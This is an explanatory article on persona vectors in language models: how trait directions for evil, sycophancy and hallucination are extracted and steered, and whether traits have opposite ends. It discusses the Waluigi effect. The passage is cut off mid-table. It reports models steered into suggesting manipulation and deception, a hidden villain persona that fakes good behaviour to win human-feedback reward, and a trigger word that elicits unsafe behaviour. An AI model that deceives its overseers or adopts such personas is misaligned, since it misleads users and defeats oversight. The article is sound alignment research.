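# Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination: do character traits in language models have two signed ends?

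## How a character trait becomes a direction in a language model

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that tracks a character trait. In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, in a project led by participants in Anthropic's Fellows program, extracted such directions for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up false information). The researchers ran their experiments on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes how they used the directions to watch a model's personality shift during a conversation or training, to counter unwanted shifts, and to find the training data that causes them.

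Steering can push a model either way along a direction. Subtracting the sycophancy vector should make the model flatter its users less. Whether subtracting more of the vector would make the model pick quarrels with them depends largely on how such vectors are made.

### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of processing stages called layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers. The list that comes out of a layer is called an activation. If an activation had only two numbers, one could draw it as a point on paper. Real models use thousands, but lengths, angles and directions work the same way.

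Layers do not overwrite the list. Each one computes something and adds the result to what was there before, and this running total is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP (a small neural network inside the layer) works on each token's list of numbers separately. Both add their results to the list, so a researcher can add their own list of numbers at, say, layer 20, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

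A model's activations change with every token, but its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only during training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. It can take little time and hardware. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious chat answers in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Steering, by contrast, changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone.

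Researchers have long known that a direction in such a space can carry a meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces persona vectors back to Word2vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers. In Word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Persona vectors apply the same arithmetic to the manner of a whole answer.

### From a description to a vector

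The pipeline starts with the name of a trait and a description in plain English. The description of evil refers to "behavior that reflects clear, harmful intent toward others", according to DeepLearning.AI's summary *Toward Steering LLM Personality*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger model, then writes pairs of system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation begins), with one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. It also writes 40 harmless questions whose answers could reveal the trait, such as what the model thinks about the treatment of animals.

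The target model, whose vector the researchers want, answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. When told to be evil, it answers that animals should suffer and die, while under the other prompt it recommends kindness. Izawa and colleagues report an extraction set of five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, or 200 samples in all. They keep a separate 20 questions for testing, so that a vector is not tested on the questions used to extract it.

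A model does not always follow its system prompt, so a second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Grant and colleagues keep a pair of answers only if the one given under the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also discard answers that the judge finds incoherent. They extracted vectors from early snapshots of a model in training, when its command of language was still poor, and the filter was crucial for getting a usable signal from those snapshots.

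For each surviving answer the researchers record the residual-stream activation at every token of the response, leave out the tokens of the prompt, and average. One answer becomes one list of numbers. They average again over all the answers that show the trait (call this set S⁺) and over all the contrast answers (S⁻), and subtract:

v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ aᵢ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the averaged activation of one answer in S⁺, aⱼ is the averaged activation of one answer in S⁻, and |S| is the number of answers in a set. The result v is the persona vector.

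The average over the evil answers alone would be a poor guide to evil, because it also reflects that the answers are in English, that they respond to questions, and that some are about animals. The contrast answers share these features, so subtracting their average cancels them and leaves whatever differs systematically between the two sets. If the evil answers happened to be shorter or more theatrical than the contrast answers, v would also include that difference, and the formula provides no way to separate it from evil.

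The procedure gives one vector for every layer, and researchers pick the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. Izawa and colleagues report that the original work used layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 16 for all three traits in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Adding, subtracting and measuring

Steering means changing the activation at the chosen layer while the model writes:

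h → h + αv

The steering coefficient α adds the trait when positive and subtracts it when negative. Lambert describes the evil vector making advice slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, leading the model to suggest manipulation and deception at 1.5, and producing extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Steering also tests whether the vector is more than a by-product of evil text. Anthropic interprets the result as cause and effect, since injecting the vector into a model that nobody has told to be evil makes it talk about unethical acts.

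Coefficients from different papers cannot be compared directly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescale the vector to make the coefficient a fraction of the typical activation size at that layer. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses the raw difference of means and sets the coefficient, α, to plus or minus 2 everywhere.

The vector also serves as a measuring rod. The projection of an activation h onto v is

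p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is how far h reaches in the direction of v. Taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, it predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait. Researchers can also compare projections between training data and a model's own answers (the "projection difference") to forecast what fine-tuning will do.

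A small example makes the three operations concrete. All its numbers are invented, and the activations have two dimensions instead of thousands. Suppose two evil answers have average activations (5, 5) and (7, 3), and two ordinary answers have (1, 1) and (3, 1). The means are (6, 4) and (2, 1), so

v = (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3), with length √(16 + 9) = 5.

Suppose the model is about to answer a new question and its activation is h = (3, 1). The projection is (3×4 + 1×3)/5 = 3. The mean of the ordinary answers projects to 2.2 and the mean of the evil ones to 7.2, so this answer will probably be close to ordinary. Adding the vector once (α = 1) moves the activation to (7, 4), whose projection is 8, a little above the evil mean. Subtracting it once (α = −1) moves the activation to (−1, −2), whose projection is −2.

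That −2 is well below anything in the example's data. We can always reach such a value by subtracting the vector again, but this doesn't tell us what kind of text the model produces there. Ordinary answers sit at 2.2 in this example, so a negative projection so far means only "further from the evil answers than the ordinary ones were". *Neural Transparency* (2025), which uses projections to predict how a chatbot will behave under a given system prompt, goes further and interprets negative values as negative expression of the trait.

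### Why a trait score stops at zero

Nearly all researchers use a trait score to measure how the model behaves after steering or fine-tuning. In the version Grant and colleagues adopt from the original work, the model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, GPT-4.1-mini rates every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the trait score is the average of the 200 ratings. A separate rating measures coherence, which is whether the answer is well formed and fits the question.

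Trait scores depend partly on which model judges the answers. When Grant and colleagues had several judge models rate the same 3,200 answers, the judges agreed closely on how the models ranked for evil, but GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient, scoring about ten points below the median of the others. Scores from the same judge can therefore be compared, but a 35 in one paper and a 45 in another may describe the same behaviour if the papers used different judges.

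*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) prints the judge's instructions for scoring sycophancy, which define 0 as "trait not present at all" and 100 as "trait strongly present". Refusals get a separate label, and no score represents the opposite of sycophancy. A reply that fairly corrects a user's mistake should therefore get 0, and so should a reply that tells a user they are wrong when they are right. For evil, a sensible answer about conflict resolution gets 0, and an answer so kind that it urges the user to give away everything they own would also get 0.

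Grant and colleagues asked several models how they would handle conflicts between groups of people. The unmodified Qwen model gave a balanced, step-by-step answer and scored 0 for evil. Another model, damaged by excessive manipulation during training, produced strings of disconnected small words and also scored 0. The coherence rating distinguishes these two answers (100 for the first, 0 for the second), but it would not distinguish an ordinary answer from a fluent, saintly one.

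The evil score also reached its floor in one of the paper's training experiments. The researchers fine-tuned the model on normal, harmless data while forcing the part of the training signal that lies along the evil vector to point away from evil. The evil score was 0.0, the same as without the forcing. The intervention may have changed nothing in the model's behaviour, or it may have made the model conspicuously benevolent. The score would be 0.0 in either case, so distinguishing them would require a second rating with its own rubric for the supposed opposite of evil.

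### What stands on the other side of the subtraction

A trait vector comes from a contrast between two sets of answers. In most of this literature, the answers in the second set merely lack the trait, so the vector does not establish what the trait's opposite is. Anthropic describes the contrast as evil against "non-evil" responses, and Izawa and colleagues call their second set of prompts "neutral". *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which runs the same pipeline on 240 traits, pairs each trait prompt with one designed to suppress the trait.

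Descriptions of the method are often looser than the method itself. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* says that the prompts emphasise a trait "and its opposite", and gives a helpful AI as the opposite of an evil one. Grant and colleagues refer in their main text to "anti-trait" data, meaning "not evil", but the actual prompt in their appendix is "You are a helpful assistant." That prompt describes the model's ordinary behaviour. A vector built on it runs from ordinary to evil, and the data behind it include no examples of behaviour that is less evil than the model's ordinary behaviour.

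Other designs contrast a trait with its actual opposite. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) extracts a vector for extraversion by contrasting an outgoing, energetic character with a reserved, introspective one. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses positive, negative and neutral prompts for each trait, which separates having the opposite trait from having neither. Both papers study personality dimensions from psychology, whose two ends already have names.

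The invented example shows why the choice of contrast set matters. Suppose someone also collects actively kind answers, and their mean activation is (6, −1). Its projection onto v = (4, 3) is 4.2, higher than the 2.2 of the ordinary answers. Kind answers would therefore score as more evil than ordinary ones, and subtracting v from an ordinary activation would move it away from the kind answers. If the kind answers had been the contrast set, the vector would have been (6, 4) − (6, −1) = (0, 5), which points in a different direction. In a real model, kind and evil answers may well fall on opposite sides of ordinary ones, but the formula does not guarantee it.

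Wu and Henriksson steer models in both directions to see how this affects the writing and grading of school answers. They name an opposite for each trait: good for evil, candid for sycophantic, and factual for hallucinating. These labels are reasonable, but each describes roughly how a decent assistant already behaves. If the trait axis has an opposite end, we would expect it to lie beyond that ordinary behavior.

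| Trait | Trait absent | Named by Wu and Henriksson | A possible far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Ordinary helpful answer | Good | Self-sacrificing or moralising kindness |
| Sycophancy | Answer that does not bend to the user's opinion | Candid | Needless contradiction |
| Hallucination | No invented facts | Factual | Professing ignorance of things the model knows |

Sycophancy is the clearest case. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, so its opposite is disagreeing regardless of correctness. A candid model agrees when the user is right and disagrees when the user is wrong, which puts candour somewhere between the two.

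Hallucination is odder because reversing it need not make a model factual. For this trait, Wu and Henriksson instruct the model to make up a plausible answer when it does not know, instead of admitting uncertainty. Reversing that gives a model that admits uncertainty, and reversing it too far gives one that claims not to know the capital of France. Being factual also takes knowledge, and there is no reason to expect that subtracting a direction will supply knowledge the weights lack.

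Evil is a difficult case because the word covers several things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers behind their vectors by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, so their evil vector mostly reflects the other two. The opposite of harming for pleasure is presumably compassion, while the opposite of harming as a means to an end is closer to having scruples. A model could have plenty of one without the other. Wu and Henriksson are inconsistent about the opposite of evil. They list "good" as the opposite of evil and "empathetic" as the opposite of apathetic, but in their results they call a grader with the evil vector subtracted "empathetic".

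### Three claims behind one phrase

A signed axis is a direction on which positive values mean more of a trait and negative values mean more of its opposite, not just less of the trait. People who treat persona vectors as signed axes may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In one sense, a trait has two signed ends if its opposite lies in the opposite direction. Researchers can test this by extracting a vector for each pole and measuring the angle between the two. *PERSONA* (2026) extracts a vector for each pole of the five standard dimensions of personality psychology, such as one for outgoing and one for solitary. If the outgoing vector is extracted using solitary answers as the contrast, and the solitary vector using outgoing answers, each vector is the other with its signs reversed, whatever the model is like inside. The angle is informative only if each pole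 has its own contrast set or both share a neutral one.

Another claim, about behaviour, is that subtracting the vector from a running model produces the opposite trait. Authors describe the effect of subtraction differently. Lambert writes that a negative α "suppresses" the trait, Izawa and colleagues that it brings out "more neutral responses", and Wu and Henriksson that it "steers toward the opposite". The behavioural claim could be false even if the geometrical claim is true and the two poles lie in exactly opposite directions. A strong subtraction may push the activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, so that the model writes badly before it shows the opposite trait. Wu and Henriksson found something similar in Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their three models, where steering away from a trait lowered the quality of answers for all seven traits they tried.

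The remaining claim is that suppressing a trait during training strengthens its opposite. This matters for preventative steering, in which developers add the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The other two claims don't determine whether this one is true. A model fine-tuned on thousands of answers that refuse to flatter might learn to contradict its users even if its directions for flattery and contradiction are unrelated. And if the two directions are exact opposites, training may still only remove the flattery, because nothing in the data rewards contradiction.

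## Three views of what lies at the other end of a trait

Subtracting a rudeness vector from a model that is already polite might have any of three results, each of which fits a different view of what a trait is. If a trait is a scale with two ends, the model might become elaborately courteous. If it is a dial that starts at zero, the model might carry on as before until its sentences become incoherent. If it is a role in a story where a villain is always likely to appear, the model might become a courteous character who turns abusive with little provocation. Researchers seldom argue for the first two views at length, and both come mainly from the way they build and describe their vectors. The third view, known as the Waluigi effect, goes back to a 2023 essay.

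### The two-ended scale

On this view, a trait is a line with opposite poles, and a model's ordinary behaviour lies somewhere between them. The argument for it is that people learn "polite" and "rude" together, and a program that predicts text has to estimate how polite a speaker is before it can guess the next word. One number is enough for that estimate, because a very polite speaker is not also very rude at the same moment. A second number for rudeness would mostly repeat the first with its sign changed, and would take up room the network could use for something else.

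Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, reaches a conclusion far from this view but describes characters in the same format. Nardo describes ChatGPT as a list of traits with signed values: polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, smart +0.3, deceitful −0.2, racist −0.7. The numbers are only illustrative, but such a list makes sense only if −0.7 means something different from 0 and both signs apply to the same concept.

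Personality psychology has measured people on scales with two ends for decades. The low end of extraversion, for example, is introversion, which has habits of its own. *PERSONA* uses the field's five standard dimensions, including both poles of each. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a language model a multiple-choice personality test that covers those five dimensions and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each score is the share of answers that pick the high-trait option. The model had learned an invented word as a cue for unsafe behaviour. It scored low on all three dark traits without the word and near the top on all three with the word in its system prompt. With the word, agreeableness and conscientiousness also fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness barely changed.

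A fall in agreeableness alongside a rise in psychopathy would be expected if kindness and malice were opposite ends of one scale. But the test is scored as if every trait had two ends. Any valid answer other than the high-trait one lowers the score, so a less agreeable model may have become hostile or merely indifferent. This scoring also suits the dark traits less well than extraversion, since most people score low on psychopathy.

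If traits are two-ended scales, subtracting a trait's vector should move an ordinary model gradually from its usual behaviour toward the opposite trait. With the evil vector, the evil score would stay at 0, but a separate rating for, say, self-sacrificing kindness would rise as the coefficient grew. Subtraction should also affect the model's coherence about as much as an addition of the same size.

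Training should move a model along the same line, so enough training against flattery should produce a model that contradicts users needlessly. Preventative steering then risks overshooting. Suppose, for illustration, that a data set would move a model 3 units towards sycophancy, and developers add 5 units of the sycophancy vector during training. To fit the same answers, training has to shift the weights 2 units the other way. When the developers remove the vector, the model is 2 units below where it started. If the scale has a far end, this shift moves the model towards needless contradiction.

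### The one-sided dial

On the rival view, a vector measures how much of a behaviour is present, on a scale whose lowest point is "none". For example, adding a vector for answering in rhyme, extracted from rhymed and unrhymed answers, should produce verse, but subtracting it from a model that is writing prose cannot make the prose rhyme any less.

The other end of evil, sycophancy or hallucination could simply be the absence of the trait, since the usual contrast answers merely lack it. Subtracting more of the trait's vector once the trait is gone may then push the activation out of its ordinary range. Because the later layers learned to process activations from real text, they are more likely to turn such an input into bad prose than into saintly or contrarian answers.

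The fullest argument against the two-ended picture comes from Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They object to treating each persona vector as a slider that a user can move up or down, and propose a map of the model's defaults instead. For each of 53 traits they take two numbers. One is the baseline B, the trait score without steering, and the other is Δ, the average rise in the score when the steering coefficient goes from 0 to 2.5. They then sort the traits:

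- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10. The model already shows it, and steering adds little.
- A trait is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with the score tending upwards as the coefficient grows.
- A trait is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if nobody can extract a usable vector, for example because the model refuses to write the answers that should show the trait.

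Zeng and colleagues conclude that training has turned some behaviours into defaults, and that steering mostly brings out departures from those defaults. If so, candour would be part of the model's normal behaviour and sycophancy would be one of many departures from it, so the two would not be opposite ends of one trait. The opposite departure, needless contradiction, would need its own vector.

The map supports the one-sided dial less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues steered only with coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and they list the lack of systematic negative sweeps as a limitation. Their scores also have a ceiling. A trait with a baseline of 95 can rise by at most 5 points, so it will count as natural whatever its vector does. Someone who believes in two-ended scales can accept every label on the map and reply that the model starts near the top of the empathy scale and near the bottom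 of the sycophancy scale, because the map doesn't show how far either scale extends. The intractable traits are harder to reconcile with this view, because a vector that nobody can extract cannot have its sign reversed.

The dial view's predictions depend on the model's starting point. If a prompt or a bad data set has made a model evil, subtracting the evil vector should bring it back to its default. If the model is behaving normally, a small subtraction should have little effect and a large one should lower its coherence, but neither should change its rating for the opposite trait. Training against a trait should at most remove it. An ordinary model need not start at zero, so one that flattered its users slightly before training may well flatter them less afterwards, but it should not begin to contradict them. In the invented example of preventative steering, the extra 2 units would either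 have no effect or do some general damage.

### The Waluigi effect

In Nintendo's Mario games, Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his ill-natured double. Nardo uses their names for the claim that training a language model to have a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit.

The argument rests on a picture of how a language model continues a text. The model has learned from the writing of a vast range of people, some of them novelists who wrote about liars and murderers. Given the beginning of a text, it predicts the next word by mixing what many possible characters would say, and weights each by how well that character fits the text so far. In simplified notation, with c standing for a character,

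P(next word | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next word | c, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters. A prompt that describes an honest, helpful assistant therefore does not install one. It raises the weight of every character whom a text might introduce in those words, and some of them are frauds.

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel would suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and is being forced to deny it. The dialogue fits both a Bob who hates croissants and a Bob who is pretending to. Similarly, outside fiction, a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them.

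The essay makes the same point in terms of description length. The complexity of a character is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits, so a character with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to specify. If a particular polite, honest and cautious assistant takes 20 bits, a rude, dishonest and reckless one might also take 20 bits from scratch. But once developers have specified the first character, specifying "the same with the signs reversed" takes perhaps 2 more bits. Stories also pair characters with their opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, and from that a reader can guess a good deal about Cruella De Vil before she appears.

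The most original part of Nardo's argument is an asymmetry between the two characters. A hidden villain can act like a hero for as long as necessary, but a hero does not act like a villain. A single hostile line therefore rules out the sincere character for good, while the hidden one remains possible however many friendly lines appear. Nardo conjectures that a long enough conversation will end with the villain, and cites the early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which turned rude in published transcripts and did not turn polite again. Nardo does not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to help. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they like, so a villain who gives the approved answers earns the same reward as a hero.

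This argument relies on signed traits as much as the two-ended scale does. On that scale, pushing a model away from evil takes it further from evil, but if the Waluigi effect is real, the same push makes evil easier to reach. An ordinary trait score will miss this because a model hiding an evil character gives the same answers as a good one, so researchers would have to look for it with provocations, role-play and long conversations. The essay is about characters in text and does not discuss vectors, but its natural extension to subtraction is that a model steered away from evil seems good on ordinary questions and turns evil more readily than an unsteered one when cued. Training against evil should likewise lower evil scores on ordinary questions and raise them under provocation.

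### Which opposite, and how good at it

"Exact opposite" is the weakest phrase in the claim. A chatbot that plays a Christian preacher could turn into a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist, depending on which feature of preachers one reverses. A chatbot that gives the same cheerful reply to every question has no opposite except one that doesn't do so. A later refinement therefore replaces the phrase with "intuitive opposite", meaning whatever people's writing tends to contrast with the trait. For sycophancy, that could equally be a needless contrarian, a blunt friend or a bully, so a researcher who tests only for contradiction might miss a reversal that takes another form.

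The same refinement separates how likely the opposite character is to appear from how competent it is. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 2 are extremely evil, with ratings of 90, and the rest get 0. Another model also gives 200 answers, of which 20 are faintly nasty, with ratings of 9, and the rest get 0. Both have an average trait score of 0.9, but the first model produces a competent villain rarely and the second produces a weak one more often. Training towards goodness might change either quantity alone. We can't tell from stories which to expect, since some have a very good hero and hardly any evil.

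The description-length argument also weakens for simple traits. A model trained on most of the internet can already produce unkind text when a user asks for it in a word, so training the model to be kind barely shortens the prompt that user needs. The reduction should be largest for elaborate characters, such as a particular corporate assistant with a long list of rules, and smallest for one-word traits like evil and sycophancy, which persona vectors track.

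### A proof with conditions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn part of the argument into a theorem. They treat a model's output probabilities as a blend of components:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible output, each Pᵢ is one component's probabilities, and the weights β add up to 1. One component, H, is the hero. Its profile v_H measures how probable each output is under H compared with H's average, on a logarithmic scale. Another component opposes H if its profile tends to be low where v_H is high.

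Now raise the hero's weight by δ, but allow the blend's log-probabilities to change by no more than ε overall. Suppose a single component W opposes H, and every component that loses weight is neutral towards H. Then, leaving out a small error term,

increase in W's weight ≥ (δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

where ⟨v_W, v_H⟩ measures how far the two profiles agree and is negative here. To put numbers in, let ‖v_H‖ be 1 and let W be the hero's mirror image, which makes the denominator 1. If δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, W must gain at least 0.15, and the neutral components must give up at least 0.35 to pay for both increases. If one person pushes on a door and the door may hardly move, somebody must be pushing from the other side.

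The theorem needs both of its conditions. If the hero's extra weight comes from other friendly components, W need not gain anything, and the full inequality has a term for this case. The bound also disappears if the model's behaviour is allowed to change as much as the hero's extra weight would change it. Fine-tuning often penalises straying from the original model, so the limit on ε is not artificial, but developers usually train a model because they want it to behave differently. Since the blend's output stays within ε, the theorem does not establish that any prompt would elicit W. Lee and colleagues offer it as a theoretical baseline, not as a finding about a particular model.

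They also prove that, for the same permitted amount of change, bringing out the villain and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening the hero alone. This gives someone who believes in the Waluigi effect a reason to like methods that evoke an unwanted trait during training. Preventative steering is one such method, though it works by a different mechanism.

### Objections to the Waluigi effect

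Critics soon found a gap in the argument that long conversations end with the model playing the villain. Suppose a hero is always civil, a hidden villain is civil in nine out of ten replies, and the two start out equally likely. Each civil reply is slight evidence for the hero. After 20 civil replies, the probability of the villain has dropped from 50% to about 11%, and even in an endless conversation the chance of seeing a hostile reply is only 50%.

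One answer is that a model can take in only a limited stretch of text. If that covers only the last 20 replies, the villain's probability never falls below 11%. A hostile reply will then come sooner or later, and a villain who stays hostile once exposed will keep the conversation hostile. But if the model can take in 200 replies, that minimum drops below one in a billion. The essay's author accepted that the collapse is not inevitable and that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

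Other objections concern the asymmetry and the evidence. Fiction has many heroes who pretend to be villains and gruff characters with kind hearts, so a hostile line can come from a good character. A villain who occasionally slips also gets more bad ratings than a hero who never does, so training on human ratings should work against the villain. Sydney may have misbehaved because it was poorly fine-tuned, and users who tricked ChatGPT into one forbidden answer often found it back to normal at the next question. More capable models may be easier to lead into strange role-play for reasons unrelated to any opposite trait. One critic called for registering predictions and then comparing how easily base models and fine-tuned models produce the opposite trait.

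*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments on rival characters, though not that test. For each of five pairs of rival types, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,000 stories, half about each type, and gave each type a distinctive reaction to a trigger. The model's assistant persona took on the reaction of the character it resembled more, though how strongly depended on the rival. A system prompt describing a dismissive, sarcastic or sabotaging persona changed which reaction the model showed. So a model can learn the behaviour of two rivals, show one by default and switch when prompted, much as Nardo supposes. But the stories taught both rivals explicitly, whereas the Waluigi effect requires that a model learn both from being taught one.

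### The white bear

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and later in two other models. They chose 17 concepts and 136 everyday prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each prompt came in five versions: one left the concept out, one asked for it, one banned it by name, one banned it by description ("a large white mammal"), and one banned something unrelated. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the concept is present.

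The banned concepts remained easy to detect. At the layer with the widest gap, the probe's average score was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.79 when the prompt banned it. Asking for the concept gave 0.76. Overall, across layers and methods, asking for the concept left the strongest trace, banning it left a somewhat weaker one, and leaving it out left by far the weakest. In a true white bear effect, the ban would leave the strongest trace, and Ramnauth and Scassellati report that their results do not consistently show this.

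The models used the banned words in 0% of answers under a ban, compared with 10% when the prompt left the concept out and 48% when they were asked to use the words. The researchers excluded rule-breaking answers from their analyses of bans, so the zero means little if that exclusion also applies to this count. Answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on a similarity scale.

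Some of the lingering trace probably comes from the prompt, because even the indirect ban describes the bear. The study also deals with instructions about topics, while the Waluigi effect is about training and character. The study supports the premise that a model has to represent what it avoids, but not the stronger idea that avoiding something makes it grow.

| View | Subtracting a trait's vector from an ordinary model | Training against the trait | Result that would count against it |
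|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ended scale | The opposite trait appears and grows with the coefficient | The model drifts towards the opposite trait | Coherence fails before the opposite appears |
| One-sided dial | Little change, then damage | The trait disappears and nothing replaces it | Fluent answers that show the opposite trait |
| Waluigi effect | The model looks better but flips more easily when provoked | The trait is rarer on ordinary questions and easier to provoke | Provocation works no better than before |

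## Whether opposite traits are opposite directions, and where zero lies

Subtracting one average activation from another always gives a vector that can be added or subtracted. This is true even if a coin toss decided which of the model's answers went into each average, in which case neither direction means anything. An evil vector is therefore no evidence that the model represents an opposite of evil. A better test is to extract a vector for each of the two opposite traits separately and check whether the vectors point in opposite directions.

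The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 numbers, and in a space that large, two directions picked at random usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. But trait vectors come from one model answering similar prompts, so their cosines can be large for reasons unrelated to the traits.

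### Ten vectors for five dimensions

The ten pole vectors in *PERSONA* come from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and form five pairs: inventive/consistent, dependable/careless, outgoing/solitary, compassionate/self-interested and nervous/calm. *PERSONA* reports strong negative cosines within the pairs as confirmation that the poles are opposites.

The extraction method makes this result hard to avoid. The system prompts that bring out the "consistent" trait instruct the model to use traditional methods and avoid innovative ones, and the prompts that suppress it instruct the model to do the reverse. An "inventive" vector made the same way would be close to the "consistent" vector with its sign reversed, so the cosine between them would be strongly negative in any model that follows the prompts.

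The cosines between different dimensions are more informative. Calm has a cosine of +0.751 with dependable and −0.714 with careless. Few people would call calm and careless opposites, so a cosine around −0.7 does not show that two traits are ends of one scale. The negative cosine here probably follows from the link between calm and dependable. If careless is roughly the reverse of dependable, any direction close to dependable will have a negative cosine with careless. *PERSONA* attributes the link between calm and dependable to a stereotype in the training text that calm people are reliable.

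The same figures show that calm and nervous are not exact opposites, even with a method that favours that result. If the nervous vector were the calm vector with its signs reversed, its cosine with careless would be +0.714, but the reported value is +0.601.

### Lines between poles that people already use

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) start with opposites that people already recognise, using scales such as joyful–miserable from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters. For each scale, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to ten scenarios in the role of characters from each end. The vector is the average activation for one end minus the average for the other.

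The researchers then compare how 385 such scales relate to each other in the model and in the human ratings. For example, if people who find a character kind also tend to find it warm, the cruel–kind and cold–warm vectors should point in nearly the same direction. The two patterns match well, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 when near-synonyms are excluded.

A straight line seems to summarise well the difference between two poles that people treat as opposites. But the study kept a scale only if raters had placed at least ten characters clearly towards each pole, which would have excluded any trait with no recognisable opposite. The vectors also don't show where the ordinary assistant falls on that line, because they aren't computed from any ordinary answers.

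This design has an advantage over persona vectors. Both sets of answers come from a model playing fictional characters, so the role-play cancels out in the subtraction. A persona vector for evil comes from comparing a model playing an evil character with the same model as an ordinary assistant, and some of the difference may come from the role-play rather than from evil.

### What one pole reveals about the other

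*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression, three concepts for which examples of each pole are easy to collect separately. It uses a conceptor, a filter that keeps many directions of an activation to different degrees, instead of a single vector. The filter keeps a share r/(r + λ) of each direction, where r is the strength of that direction in the example activations and λ is a constant, so it keeps 90% of a direction when r = 9λ and 10% when r = λ/9.

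The researchers ran 100 pairs of contrasting sentences through three models and found the ten directions that account for most of the activations. They then computed how much of the mean difference between the poles, the vector ordinary steering would use, lies within those directions. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the share was at least 95% when they found the directions using sentences from both poles and about 10% when they used sentences from only one. The gap was smaller in a Qwen model and for political leaning.

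These figures seem to suggest that nobody could find the line from negative to positive by studying positive sentences alone. Arithmetic explains much of the gap, however. When someone pools two sets of equal size, the variance along the line joining their averages is

pooled variance = average variance within the sets + ¼ × (distance between the averages)²

If the variance within each set is 1 and the averages are 6 apart, the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and nine-tenths of it comes from the gap. A set of only positive sentences has no such gap, so the line does not stand out. Any two distinct sets of sentences would give the same result, whether or not they were opposites.

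A follow-up with five models, *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, shows how much depends on the point from which one measures the activations. The test uses 20 directions and measures how much of the mean difference they cover in a group of texts left out of the fitting, such as reviews from a new domain. These are the percentages for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B:

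| Measured from | Both poles | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set's own average | 75.5 | 52.3 | 48.4 |
| A shared centre | 75.4 | 78.1 | 80.2 |

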